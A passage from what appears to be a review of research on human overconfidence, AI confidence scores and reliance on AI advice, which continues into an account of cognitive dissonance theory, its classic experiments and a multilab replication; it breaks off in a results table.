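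Vodrahalli and colleagues also describe two different users whom an exaggerated score would help in theory. One is overconfident in the ordinary sense: when she is 80% sure of an answer, she is right 64% of the time. The other may know her own accuracy but follows advice only if its confidence is at least ten points higher than hers. If she were 60% sure, she would reject advice with an accurate score of 65% but follow it if the score were shown as 75%. The experiments show that exaggeration can help, but they don't show which kind of user it helped.

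In the first city experiment, by contrast, inflated scores made the AI less helpful. That AI was only slightly better than people working alone, which probably explains much of the difference. Following an adviser too often does little harm when it is far better than the user, but when the two are close in ability, the user needs to know when to keep her own answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI generally outperformed individual participants, that their method misleads users, and that it isn't ready for practical use.

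*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) draws on prospect theory, an account of decisions under risk in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. With the values used in the study, people perceive a displayed 90% as about 79%, so a system should display 90% to convey 79%. In the experiments, 150 people decided whether to cancel outdoor plans because of rain, and 175 decided whether to approve loans. Calibrating the scores barely changed how closely decisions followed the model's predictions. Calibrating the scores and then exaggerating them this way produced a closer match, although people did not report more trust. But a closer match isn't necessarily a better decision, and the people deciding about rain had no forecast of their own to be overconfident about.

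Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, looked for a way to account for the user's confidence without exaggerating the AI's. In their card game, 703 participants saw some of the cards in a pile, guessed the colour of a card drawn from it and then saw the AI's confidence that the card was red. In one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that people's confidence matched the AI's poorly, even though the AI was perfectly calibrated. They then recalibrated the AI's scores separately for people who were confident and people who were unsure. This raised the rate of best possible guesses by only about two percentage points. The evidence for an improvement was strong when people's first guess was already the best one and weak otherwise.

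### Confidence in catching the machine's errors

The original argument can still work if people are overconfident about something other than their own answers, such as their ability to notice when the machine is wrong. That kind of overconfidence could matter a great deal for people who ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own, a situation the disagreement formula doesn't cover.

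Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time and displays an honest 70%. A user reads each answer and rejects it if something looks wrong. Let *d* be the share of wrong answers that she catches, and assume for simplicity that she never rejects a right one. The chance that an answer is right once it has passed her check is

*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)]

Suppose an AI gives an answer a well-calibrated confidence score of 70%, and a user checks the answer and finds no error. If she catches 30% of errors, the probability that the answer is correct is now 77%. If she believes that she catches 80%, she will put it at 92%. She trusts the answer too much because she is overconfident in her own judgement, even though the score was well calibrated.

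A person can hold this belief while knowing that AI systems make mistakes. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), a survey of 1,503 people in the United States, 70% of respondents thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents also described checking its output, for example against other online sources, but their descriptions don't show how many errors the checks catch.

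To test the premise, researchers would need to plant errors in an AI's answers, ask people what share they expect to catch, and compare this with the share they do catch. The people who overestimate their share the most should accept the most wrong answers. Researchers could run a stronger test by telling a randomly chosen half of the participants how many errors they had missed. If overconfidence about checking causes over-reliance, that half should afterwards accept fewer wrong answers than the other half.

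*EduPanel* (2026) comes close to the first part of this test. The researchers planted errors among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and had experts review the ratings. The experts agreed less with a planted error than with a correct rating 77% of the time, but they detected only 29% of errors of two points on the rating scale and 55% of errors of four points. They then changed their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% without one, so noticing a problem had little effect on whether they changed their ratings. A full test would therefore have to measure reliance as well as detection, and record beforehand how well the experts expected to do.

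*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) made a similar comparison between people's confidence and their accuracy, but in telling real photographs from AI-generated ones. Accuracy rose with confidence, from about 30% near the bottom of a seven-point confidence scale to 82% at the top. Confidence therefore gave some indication of how well people spotted fakes, but recognising a synthetic image is a different skill from finding a mistake in an adviser's answer.

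Poor checking alone would not show that people overrate their ability to spot errors. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) reports that advice made people more confident in both themselves and the AI, while they did too little to verify the advice. They may have overrated their ability to spot errors, but they may also have found checking tedious.

### Certainty about a first impression

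Overprecision can also repair the argument. After trying a system a few times, a new user is more certain of her opinion of it than those few trials justify, so she changes her mind too slowly when it later makes errors.

Suppose the system gets nine of her first ten questions right and 24 of the next forty. If she counts every answer equally, she should estimate its accuracy at 33 out of 50, or 66%. If she weights the first ten answers as if they were a hundred, she will estimate it at 81%. She could therefore keep trusting inflated scores long after her experience gave her reason to doubt them, which would be a mistake by both the evidence standard and the accuracy standard.

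The same stubbornness produces too little trust after a bad start. If the system had got only three of the first ten right, equal weighting would give 54% and the overprecise user would say 39%. Overprecision therefore explains too much trust only if first impressions are also too favourable. Some older evidence suggests they can be, at least among novices. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) found that novices always overestimated the accuracy of a poor system, while experts were influenced by whether its errors came early. Experts with a bad first impression lost trust and said they didn't want to use the system again.

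To show that overprecision is responsible, researchers would have to measure how certain people are as well as what they believe. They could adapt Moore and Healy's method by asking users for a range they are 90% sure contains the system's accuracy, then checking how often it does. People with the narrowest ranges should then be the slowest to respond to new evidence. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) partly does this by asking people for their beliefs about an AI's accuracy and comparing the changes with those that follow from probability theory. Researchers could create the favourable impression in the same way as *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), whose participants heard that an AI was 85% accurate and saw training examples that matched, then received predictions that were right only 58.3% of the time.

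The best recent evidence suggests that people revise a first impression quickly when they get clear feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots, along with an AI's claim about which colour had more dots and its confidence in that claim. In each of 50 rounds, participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. The two colours had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help participants, and the AI was right half the time.

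Li and Steyvers describe each person's reading of the score with the equation

log[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × log[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

where *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* the accuracy the person believes it implies. A higher *b* means more trust at every score, and *w* measures how strongly belief responds to the score. After each answer, their model adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the gap between what the person expected and what happened. They estimate that people began with an average *b* of 0.60 and *w* of 0.69. Someone with those values would read a score of 50% as 65% and a score of 90% as 89%, so the starting impression was indeed favourable.

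Among people with an overconfident AI, the share of its wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% in the first ten trials to 19% in the last ten, and their overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%. If they had been strongly overprecise about their first impression, they should have learned much more slowly. But the conditions were unusually favourable for learning, because feedback was instant and always correct, and someone who knew the pattern could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. A person who asks a chatbot for legal or medical information may never find out whether the answer was right.

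Learning was harder when Li and Steyvers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% of participants failed to reach 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. Li and Steyvers attribute this to the difficulty of overriding an initial belief that higher confidence means higher accuracy. But by the end, the average *w* among those who failed had fallen from a clearly positive value to 0.01. Most of them had apparently stopped using the score without working out that they should reverse it, which would not be expected of people too sure of their first impression.

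## Experiments on self-confidence and reliance on AI

If the disagreement formula describes how people think, those who overrate their own answers should follow an AI too little. The simplest test is to check whether people who overrate themselves more also reject good advice more often. A correlation wouldn't show that overrating oneself causes the rejection, so a few researchers have also tried to change people's self-confidence and measured the effect on their reliance.

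### People who overestimate their scores

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people who do badly at a task to overestimate how well they did. In the experiment, 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions, each about a short paragraph. After answering each question, they saw an AI's answer without a confidence score and could then change their own. They did two sets of six questions, and the AI was right on four in each set. After each set, they estimated how many of their final answers were right. This estimate measures overestimation because it covers a whole set of answers.

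As the formula predicts, participants who overestimated their scores relied on the AI less and did worse. However, they made their estimates after the advice, so their reliance could affect whether they counted as overestimating. Suppose two participants can each solve two of the six questions alone but think they can solve four. One adopts all the AI's answers, gets four right and estimates four. The other keeps her own answers, gets two right and also estimates four. Both were equally overconfident at the start, but only the second appears to overestimate.

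He and colleagues could therefore have found a correlation even if people's opinion of themselves had no effect on their reliance. The same problem may also explain why participants who underestimated their scores relied on the AI more appropriately than those whose estimates were accurate, because following good advice would have raised their scores above what they expected.

In the first of three studies in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), 94 people read 20 short profiles listing details such as age, education and occupation, and guessed whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before seeing the prediction of an AI that was right on 15 of the 20, then gave a final answer. Ma and colleagues calculated each participant's expected calibration error with the formula researchers use for AI systems. People with larger calibration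 errors tended to show more under-reliance (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34).

This measure ignores the direction of the error and mixes overestimation with overprecision. The correlations may also partly reflect ability, because Ma and colleagues counted every wrong final answer as a reliance error, whatever the participant had answered first. A wrong answer counted as under-reliance if the AI was right and as over-reliance if the AI was wrong. Suppose two people ignore the AI and always state 75% confidence, but one is right 75% of the time and the other 60%. The first has a calibration error of zero and the second 0.15. If each person is wrong equally often when the AI is right and when it is wrong, the second also has a rate of 40% instead of 25% for both kinds of reliance error, although neither person took any advice.

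A more informative analysis in the same study showed that when participants disagreed with the AI, they made more mistakes if they had been sure of a wrong answer or unsure of a right one than if their confidence had been appropriate. That would happen if people kept the answers they were sure of and gave up the ones they doubted. This explanation is consistent with the finding in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that confident people were less likely to adopt conflicting advice.

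Ma and colleagues showed the AI's confidence to 50 of their 94 participants. This group over-relied on the AI less and under-relied on it more than the other participants, but accuracy did not differ. The scores were well calibrated, and people who saw them seem to have become more cautious about the AI in general.

### Measuring self-knowledge separately

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) kept reliance on AI from affecting their measure of self-confidence. They showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 participants also saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the other 239 never saw one. They measured everyone's ability and calibration on the photographs without AI help, and the benefit of the AI on the rest.

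The AI's estimates were calibrated, and only about 6% of people working alone were as accurate as the AI. People's average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, and almost 80% of them were overconfident. Access to the AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%, but 68% of the people who had access would have done better by copying its answers.

People gained more from the AI if they were worse at the task and if their confidence was closer to their accuracy. The table shows the gains that Caplin and colleagues' estimates imply for people one standard deviation above or below the average on each measure.

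| | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

As expected, more confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost more where it was wrong. Caplin and colleagues cite a similar result from Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2024), who found that confident participants in a hiring task were less likely to replace all their own choices with an algorithm's.

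Caplin and colleagues randomised access to the AI but not calibration, so something else about well-calibrated people may have helped them. Adjusting for scores on a standard reasoning test barely changed the estimate, which suggests that general intelligence was not the main reason. The AI was also better than nearly everyone, so anyone who deferred to it more was likely to gain. Because most people were overconfident, the better calibrated among people of equal ability were mostly the less confident. An experiment with a weaker AI would show more clearly whether accurate self-knowledge helps or whether being less confident is enough.

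If the relationship is causal, more accurate self-knowledge could reduce inequality. Caplin and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 5.8 points without AI and 3.9 points with it. In a simulation where everyone was perfectly calibrated, the gap with AI fell to 2.3 points, because the people with the least ability also tended to judge their own performance least accurately. The journal version, *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

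### Preferring one's own judgement

People might follow an AI too little even if they don't think they are better than it. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 403 people to choose whether an algorithm's estimate or a human's would determine their bonus in a task about air traffic from US states. For a randomly chosen half, the human estimate was their own, and for the rest it was another participant's. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, but only 66% did when the alternative was their own.

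Participants also had more confidence in their own estimates (2.86 on average) than in a stranger's (2.53). Because Logg and colleagues had assigned participants at random, their own estimates should have been no better on average, so this is overplacement relative to other people. They had much more confidence in the algorithm (3.76), so they did not overplace themselves relative to it. People can evidently overrate themselves relative to their peers and still defer to a machine. The 22-point difference in choices may reflect overplacement, but some participants may have preferred to earn the bonus with their own work.

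People can also trust a system without relying on it much. In an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues, which He and colleagues describe, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less.

In another experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 people recruited online. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and forecast three events: Tesla's car deliveries in 2016, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice that it would leave the European Union. They then received identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people, and could revise their answers. The professionals moved about 0.6 standard deviations less towards the advice than the online participants did. The online participants gave the advice more weight when it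 was labelled as coming from an algorithm, but the professionals heavily discounted it under either label. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the online participants'.

Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals lost accuracy by ignoring the algorithm. That may be right, but three forecasts are weak evidence, and the advice was not consistently good. On their scale, where 0 is perfect and 2 is as wrong as possible, the advice scored 0.08 for Tesla, 0.42 for Britain and 1.55 for the sanctions, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have done better, with a score of 0.50. The professionals' lower accuracy therefore depended on how the advice happened to combine with their first forecasts, and ignoring it could have made them more accurate on a different set of events.

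The comparison also doesn't establish that overconfidence was responsible. Logg and colleagues' two groups differed in more than expertise. For example, 67 of the 70 professionals were men, compared with about half of the online participants. Experts can also use an AI's predictions and still not benefit from them. Caplin and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists gained nothing from an AI that was more accurate than about three quarters of them. The radiologists used its predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own.

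Self-confidence also does not always predict how much advice people take. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight and said how likely they were to be within ten pounds. Their confidence was unrelated to how far they then moved their estimates towards the advice. They could move part of the way, whereas most of the studies above made participants choose between two answers, so that a small difference in confidence can decide the outcome.

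Confidence in one's own ability may also encourage useful scrutiny of AI output. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers and 936 occasions on which they used generative AI. Workers who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more effort in evaluating and directing its output. These are self-reports, and people who are confident in their abilities may also be confident that they check things carefully.

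### Training people to judge themselves better

To find out whether self-confidence causes people to accept or reject advice, researchers have to change people's self-confidence. In their second study, Ma and colleagues compared three ways of doing so with 241 people, who did the same income task without AI. One group had to explain why their answer might be wrong before stating their confidence. Another could bet up to ten coins on each answer and later exchange their coins for real money. The third, the feedback group, first practised on 20 extra profiles, learned the right answer each time and saw a record of when they had been too sure or not sure enough.

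Explaining the opposite answer and practising with feedback both brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy than in an untrained group, but betting did not. All three trained groups answered more accurately than the untrained group. Yet untrained participants rated their own self-confidence as more appropriate than participants in the two successful groups rated theirs, so these ratings are a poor guide to how well people's confidence matches their accuracy.

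In the third study, 57 people received the feedback training and 60 did not. All of them then made the income judgements with an AI that displayed its confidence. The trained group's self-confidence was better calibrated, and they showed significantly less under-reliance, but the groups did not differ significantly in over-reliance.

When they disagreed with the AI, trained participants more often followed whichever side was more confident. They switched to the AI's answer in 27% of disagreements, which was not significantly different from the untrained group, so the training did not simply make people more willing to take advice. This result is the best evidence in the three studies that self-confidence affects reliance, although it concerns how well confidence matches accuracy rather than overconfidence specifically. The shares of overconfident and underconfident answers fell slightly with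 training, but neither drop was statistically significant.

The reduction in under-reliance is harder to interpret. The feedback session also gave participants 20 questions of practice, and the trained participants got 78% of answers right before seeing any advice, more than the untrained group and slightly more than the AI's 75%. Ma and colleagues count every wrong final answer as under-reliance if the AI was right, so their measure falls whenever people get better at the task. They also measured accuracy on only the questions where participants and the AI disagreed, which depends less on how well people do by themselves, and found no significant improvement. Practice may also explain why over-reliance didn't change. Learning the usual signs of a high income helps people judge typical profiles, which the AI also tends to get right, but helps little with the unusual ones that the AI gets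 wrong.

Researchers could separate the two effects by giving all participants the same practice questions and answers, but showing only a random half of them a record of their own confidence. If that half then rejected fewer of the AI's correct answers when they disagreed with it, better self-knowledge would be the likely reason.

Trained participants made fewer mistakes when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but more when it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Anyone who follows the AI only when it is more confident than they are will be misled in the latter cases, which occur even with good calibration. In the 20 profiles that Ma and colleagues selected for the first study, a well-calibrated AI still gave six right answers with low confidence and one wrong answer with high confidence. Inflated scores would add to such cases, and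 Ma and colleagues advise designers to check the AI's calibration before training its users.

He and colleagues also tried to correct how participants judged their own performance. Between the two sets of logic questions, some participants completed a four-question tutorial that showed the right answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The tutorial made their estimates of their own scores more accurate, but the overall improvement in appropriate reliance was small and not statistically significant. Participants who had overestimated their scores relied on the AI more appropriately afterwards, while those who had underestimated theirs relied on it less appropriately and got fewer answers right.

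This decline may have occurred because people who learned they were better than they had thought began to trust themselves over the AI. He and colleagues similarly suggest that the tutorial gave these participants an illusion of superiority to the AI. But the AI was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions, compared with a third of the others, so the tutorial may also have lowered their opinion of the AI. Chance could also have contributed. People who scored higher than they expected on the first set had probably been somewhat lucky, and would tend to do worse on the second set with or without a tutorial.

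### How an AI's answer changes self-confidence

Self-confidence may be a cause of reliance, but it can also be a result. In Logg and colleagues' first weight-estimation experiment, people's average confidence rose from 71% to 80% after they received advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, and from 71% to 75% after they received the same advice labelled as coming from other people. The advice was only one pound off the true weight, so the increases may have been justified.

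The second experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* tested whether seeing a model's answer raises people's confidence more than their accuracy. People answered yes-or-no reasoning questions and gave the probability that they were right. Some then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, others saw the answer and the model's confidence in it, and a control group saw neither. Everyone could then revise their answer and their confidence.

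Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 percentage points, but confidence rose by more. Overconfidence started at about four points and increased by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 points with the answer and its confidence score. Adding the score did not significantly improve accuracy. The comparison was randomised, so the models' output caused the increase in overconfidence. The measure of overconfidence again mixes overestimation with overprecision.

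Nearly all of the change came from people who had been less sure than average. When they saw both the answer and the score, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1. Those who had been surer than average changed very little on either measure. When the models' confidence was between 80% and 90%, seeing the answer did not improve people's accuracy but still made them more overconfident.

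An increase like this doesn't require people to overrate their own ability. Suppose a user knows that she is right 60% of the time, and a model that is right 65% of the time displays 90% confidence. If their errors are independent and she believes the score, she should be 93% sure when the model agrees with her, because

P(both right, given that they agree) = *pq* / [*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)]

where *p* is her accuracy and *q* the model's. With the model's true accuracy, the figure is 74%. When they disagree, she will switch to the model's answer and be 86% sure of it, although it has only a 55% chance of being right. By always ending with the model's answer, she raises her accuracy from 60% to 65%, but her average confidence is now about 90%.

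She has become both more accurate and much more overconfident, the same combination as in the experiment, even though she judges herself accurately and is wrong only to believe the score. The models in the experiment also overstated their accuracy, by 20 points or more. Participants' overconfidence rose far less than the 25 points in this example, so most of them probably discounted the models' scores, but not by enough.

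This makes it hard to explain misplaced trust by overconfidence measured after the advice. A person who believes an inflated score will become overconfident in her final answer, so researchers who find that overconfident people believed the score may only have measured the same thing twice. They need to measure self-confidence before the advice, preferably on separate questions, as Caplin and colleagues did.

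### Confidence that outlasts the advice

People's self-confidence moved towards an AI's in the randomised experiment *As Confidence Aligns*, and according to Koch, this effect lasted after the AI was gone. Participants who had worked with a highly confident AI remained more confident in their own judgement. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced the effect but did not remove it.

If borrowed confidence persists in this way, it could eventually make people rely on AI less. According to the disagreement formula, a user who has become too sure of her own answers will be harder to persuade the next time an AI contradicts her. The same inflated scores could therefore cause over-reliance when she first sees them and under-reliance later, when she uses a system with better-calibrated scores. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a confident or a cautious AI, then give everyone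 the same new adviser and compare how often each group follows it.

People also seem to overestimate how well they do on a whole test when they use AI. Koch describes two studies from *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2026), in which 246 and then 452 people answered logical reasoning questions like those in the American law-school admission test. In the first study, people with access to a language model scored about three points above a normative baseline but estimated their scores about four points too high, which is overestimation in Moore and Healy's sense.

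The usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate their scores the most, shrank or disappeared among people using the model. Koch attributes this to AI separating the quality of people's work from their understanding of it. A weak student and a strong one can submit similarly polished answers, and if both judge themselves by what they submitted, both will think they did well. There may also be a simpler statistical reason, which is that people's scores differ less when a model does much of the work, so weak and strong performers can't differ as much in how far they overestimate.

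Neither explanation shows that overestimation made people rely on the model. Someone who copied every answer from a model she believed was nearly always right would overestimate her score without having any particular opinion of her own reasoning. To distinguish overconfidence in her own reasoning from overconfidence in the model, researchers would have to ask her separately how many questions she thought she could have answered alone and how many she thought the model got right.

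AI use can make people underconfident as well as overconfident. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* tested participants on diagnostic decisions, varying how much an AI helped them remember information and judge what it meant. Those who worked unaided had the closest match between confidence and accuracy. Help with judgement made people overconfident, but help with both memory and judgement made them underconfident.

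Perhaps people who still had to remember the evidence felt they had reached the diagnosis themselves, while those who had handed over both tasks felt they had contributed little. If so, two people could use the same AI judgement and later make opposite mistakes when an AI disagreed with them.

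## What cognitive dissonance theory claims and how well it has held up

Cognitive dissonance, the other proposed explanation of misplaced trust, concerns how people's beliefs change after they act, for example by following a machine's advice. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed the theory in 1957.

### When beliefs conflict

Festinger used "cognition" to mean any piece of knowledge people have about themselves or their surroundings, including what they think and what they have done. Many pairs of cognitions are unrelated. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues describe two related cognitions as dissonant if the opposite of one follows from the other. Related cognitions that fit together are consonant.

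"Follows" here means that people would expect it, even if logic doesn't require it. Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959) describes a man who believes one thing and has publicly said the opposite. Doing this involves no logical contradiction, but people normally say what they believe, so his statement and his belief don't fit.

According to the theory, dissonance is unpleasant, and the more of it people feel, the harder they try to reduce it. Festinger and Carlsmith make its size depend on the ratio

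D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of the cognitions that conflict with a particular one and C is the sum of those that support it. Tueanrat and Alamanos (2026), in *Cognitive Dissonance Theory*, add that each counts in proportion to its importance, and they illustrate the theory with Festinger's example of a smoker. Suppose his knowledge that smoking damages his health has an importance of 6 and his enjoyment of it has an importance of 2. The ratio is then 6/8, or 0.75.

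The smoker can remove the conflict by giving up smoking or by deciding that it is harmless. He can also make the danger seem less important, perhaps by telling himself that a car crash is more likely to kill him. If that lowers its importance to 2, the ratio falls to 0.5. Or he can add a supporting belief, such as that smoking keeps him slim. If he gives this belief an importance of 4, the ratio again falls to 0.5. Tueanrat and Alamanos count overconfidence in one's own position as one of the supporting beliefs people add, so dissonance may itself cause overconfidence.

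These weights are invented, and the theory has no unit for measuring them. Researchers can therefore use the formula to predict that one situation will produce more dissonance than another, but not how much. According to the theory, people will also change whatever resists change least, which is hard to know in advance. Tueanrat and Alamanos describe a review by McGrath (2017) that distinguishes seven ways of reducing dissonance, including forgetting the conflict and denying responsibility for it. When people in an experiment don't change their beliefs, a researcher can always suppose that they used one of the other ways.

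Dissonance is also easy to confuse with surprise, disagreement or an ordinary change of belief. Suppose a woman buys a car and then reads a review that calls the model unreliable. Dissonance is the discomfort of knowing both that she chose the car and that it is unreliable. It gives her a motive to dismiss the review that someone who hadn't bought the car would lack. Surprise requires only that she expected something else, and she can disagree with the reviewer without being troubled. If the review convinces her and she thinks less of the car, she has revised her belief, as she would have done about a car she didn't own.

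### One dollar or twenty

The formula implies that the more people are paid to say something they don't believe, the less they should come to believe it. The money is a good reason for saying it, so it adds to C. Reinforcement theory, an influential account at the time, predicted that larger rewards would change attitudes more.

Festinger and Carlsmith tested this with 71 male students at Stanford University. Each student spent half an hour filling and emptying a tray of spools with one hand, then another half hour giving pegs quarter turns. The experimenter told some of them that his usual assistant was away and offered them either $1 or $20 to fill in by telling a waiting student, who secretly worked for the researchers, that the tasks had been enjoyable. A control group received no such request. An interviewer who did not know what anyone had been paid then asked the students to rate the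 tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting), supposedly as part of a separate survey.

The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 among students paid $20 and +1.35 among those paid $1. The difference between the two paid groups was statistically significant (p = 0.03), although each group had only 20 students.

Festinger and Carlsmith discarded the results of 11 other students, all from the paid groups. Five of these had refused the job or told the waiting student that the tasks were boring. They may have disliked the tasks more than most, so leaving them out could have raised the ratings of the paid groups relative to the control group. Their exclusion explains less of the gap between the $1 and $20 groups, because these responses were about equally common in both. A larger weakness is that Festinger and Carlsmith did not ask in any of the four interview questions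 whether the students had felt uncomfortable, and instead inferred the dissonance from the change it was supposed to explain.

### Choosing between similar things

Jack Brehm introduced the second classic design, free choice, in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's falls. According to dissonance theory, the rejected item's good points and the chosen item's bad points conflict with the choice. This conflict is greatest when the items are close in value, and people reduce it by coming to value the chosen item more and the rejected one less.

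Researchers measure the result as the change in the chosen item's rating minus the change in the rejected item's rating, called the spreading of alternatives. If a person rates two snacks at 50, chooses one, and later rates it at 54 and the other at 47, the spread is 4 − (−3) = 7.

### Conditions that later researchers added

Brehm and Arthur Cohen argued in 1962 that dissonance changes attitudes only when people have freely chosen to act. Someone who had no choice can blame the act on whoever gave the order. Researchers then began to vary choice instead of payment. In the usual experiment, called induced compliance, everyone writes an essay against their own opinion, but the experimenter reminds only some of them that they may refuse.

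Others added that the act must have unwanted consequences that the person could foresee and feels responsible for. By this account, a student who argues for higher tuition fees will feel dissonance only if she could have refused, knew that the university might act on her arguments and feels responsible for the outcome. Buttlar and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 that cast doubt on the need for unwanted consequences, because people changed their attitudes without seeing any negative consequences.

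A further revision makes the threat to a person's self-image central. Steele and Liu (1983) found that people who wrote essays that conflicted with their opinions changed their attitudes less if they had affirmed a value that was important to them. The affirmation did not remove the conflict, which suggests that inconsistency alone was not what troubled them. But Festinger's theory can explain the same result if affirming the value made the essay seem less important. The evidence is also thin, since the groups averaged about 13 people in one experiment and six in another.

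### Bem's explanation without discomfort

In the 1960s Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory as another explanation of the same experiments. He argued that people often work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they have done and the circumstances. An observer who sees a student praise a task for $20 learns little about what the student thinks, because the money explains the praise. A student who praises it for $1 is more likely to mean it. Students who reason about themselves in this way will rate the task more highly after being paid $1 than after being paid $20, without feeling any discomfort. Similarly, a person who has chosen one snack over another may infer that she likes it better.

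Both theories fit the ratings from 1959, so researchers looked for evidence that discomfort plays a part. In an experiment by Zanna and Cooper (1974), giving people something else to blame for their tension prevented the change in attitude. Bem's theory doesn't involve tension, so it doesn't predict this result. But the experiment had only 70 people in seven groups, which is a weak basis for deciding between the theories.

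### Do choices change preferences?

The free-choice design has a statistical problem whichever theory is right. Suppose a person rates two snacks at 50, but her ratings are imprecise and her real preferences are 55 for one and 45 for the other. She will probably choose the one she likes better, and if her second ratings are accurate, the spread between them will grow from 0 to 10 even though her preferences haven't changed.

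Chen and Risen pointed this out in 2010 and devised a control group whose members rate the items twice before choosing. A choice cannot affect ratings that people have already given, but the control group still showed a spread. Researchers therefore have to measure any effect of choosing by how much larger the spread is when people choose after the first rating and before the second.

Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, used this method with pictures of 108 sweet snacks. The spread averaged 5.0 points for the 65 people who chose between the first and second ratings, and 2.6 for the 58 who chose after both. About half of the apparent effect was therefore a product of the method. Lee and Daunizeau cite several earlier studies that also found a larger spread when people chose before the second rating.

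They explain the remainder without dissonance. When two options seem equally good, people think harder about them and notice things they had missed, for example that one snack contains nuts. This moves their valuations of the options apart until they are confident enough to choose. On this account, the preference changes before the decision and helps produce it.

To compare the accounts, Lee and Daunizeau asked people how sure they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. The table shows the predicted relationship between each measure and the spread, along with the standardised regression coefficients they found.

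| Measure | If people reduce dissonance after choosing | If people reconsider while choosing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater difference between first ratings | Smaller spread | Smaller spread | −0.295 |
| Greater certainty about first ratings | Larger spread | Smaller spread | −0.065 |
| Greater confidence in the choice | Smaller spread | Larger spread | +0.200 |

The results match the second account, but the test is less decisive than it looks. Lee and Daunizeau worked out the predictions for dissonance themselves and say that, as far as they know, nobody had stated them before. They also asked about confidence after the choice, when people might already have become more confident by reducing their dissonance.

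The statistical problem could also produce this pattern. People's ratings are probably less precise when they are unsure of them, and imprecise ratings create a larger spread even when preferences stay the same. The control group was meant to rule this out, but the effect of certainty did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.096), and the difference in the effect of confidence was barely significant (p = 0.049).

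Lee and Daunizeau accept that some preference change may come after the decision. They cite an experiment in which people chose between items they could not see, which left them nothing to reconsider. Their ratings of the chosen items still rose relative to the others, but by only 0.07, compared with 0.38 in a similar study with visible items. One study of memory found preference change only when people could remember which item they had chosen, as one might expect if they were justifying the choice, but another found normal changes in patients with amnesia.

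### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test of induced compliance in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries and published their analysis plan in advance. They modelled the study on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group and found an effect of 2.40 standard deviations. Later reviews of similar experiments put the average effect much lower, at 0.51 or 0.81.

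In most laboratories, students read that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees and wanted arguments in favour. They had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs. The experimenter told the low-choice group to begin, but reminded the high-choice group that taking part was voluntary and had them sign a form. A third group, also reminded that taking part was voluntary, suggested other policies for the university to examine. Everyone then rated their support for the rise from 1 to 9, and in 37 laboratories they had also rated it at least a week earlier.

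| Group | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support afterwards (1–9) | Change in support | Uncomfortable (1–5) | Conflicted (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the rise, high choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.13 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the rise, low choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.16 | 2.66 |
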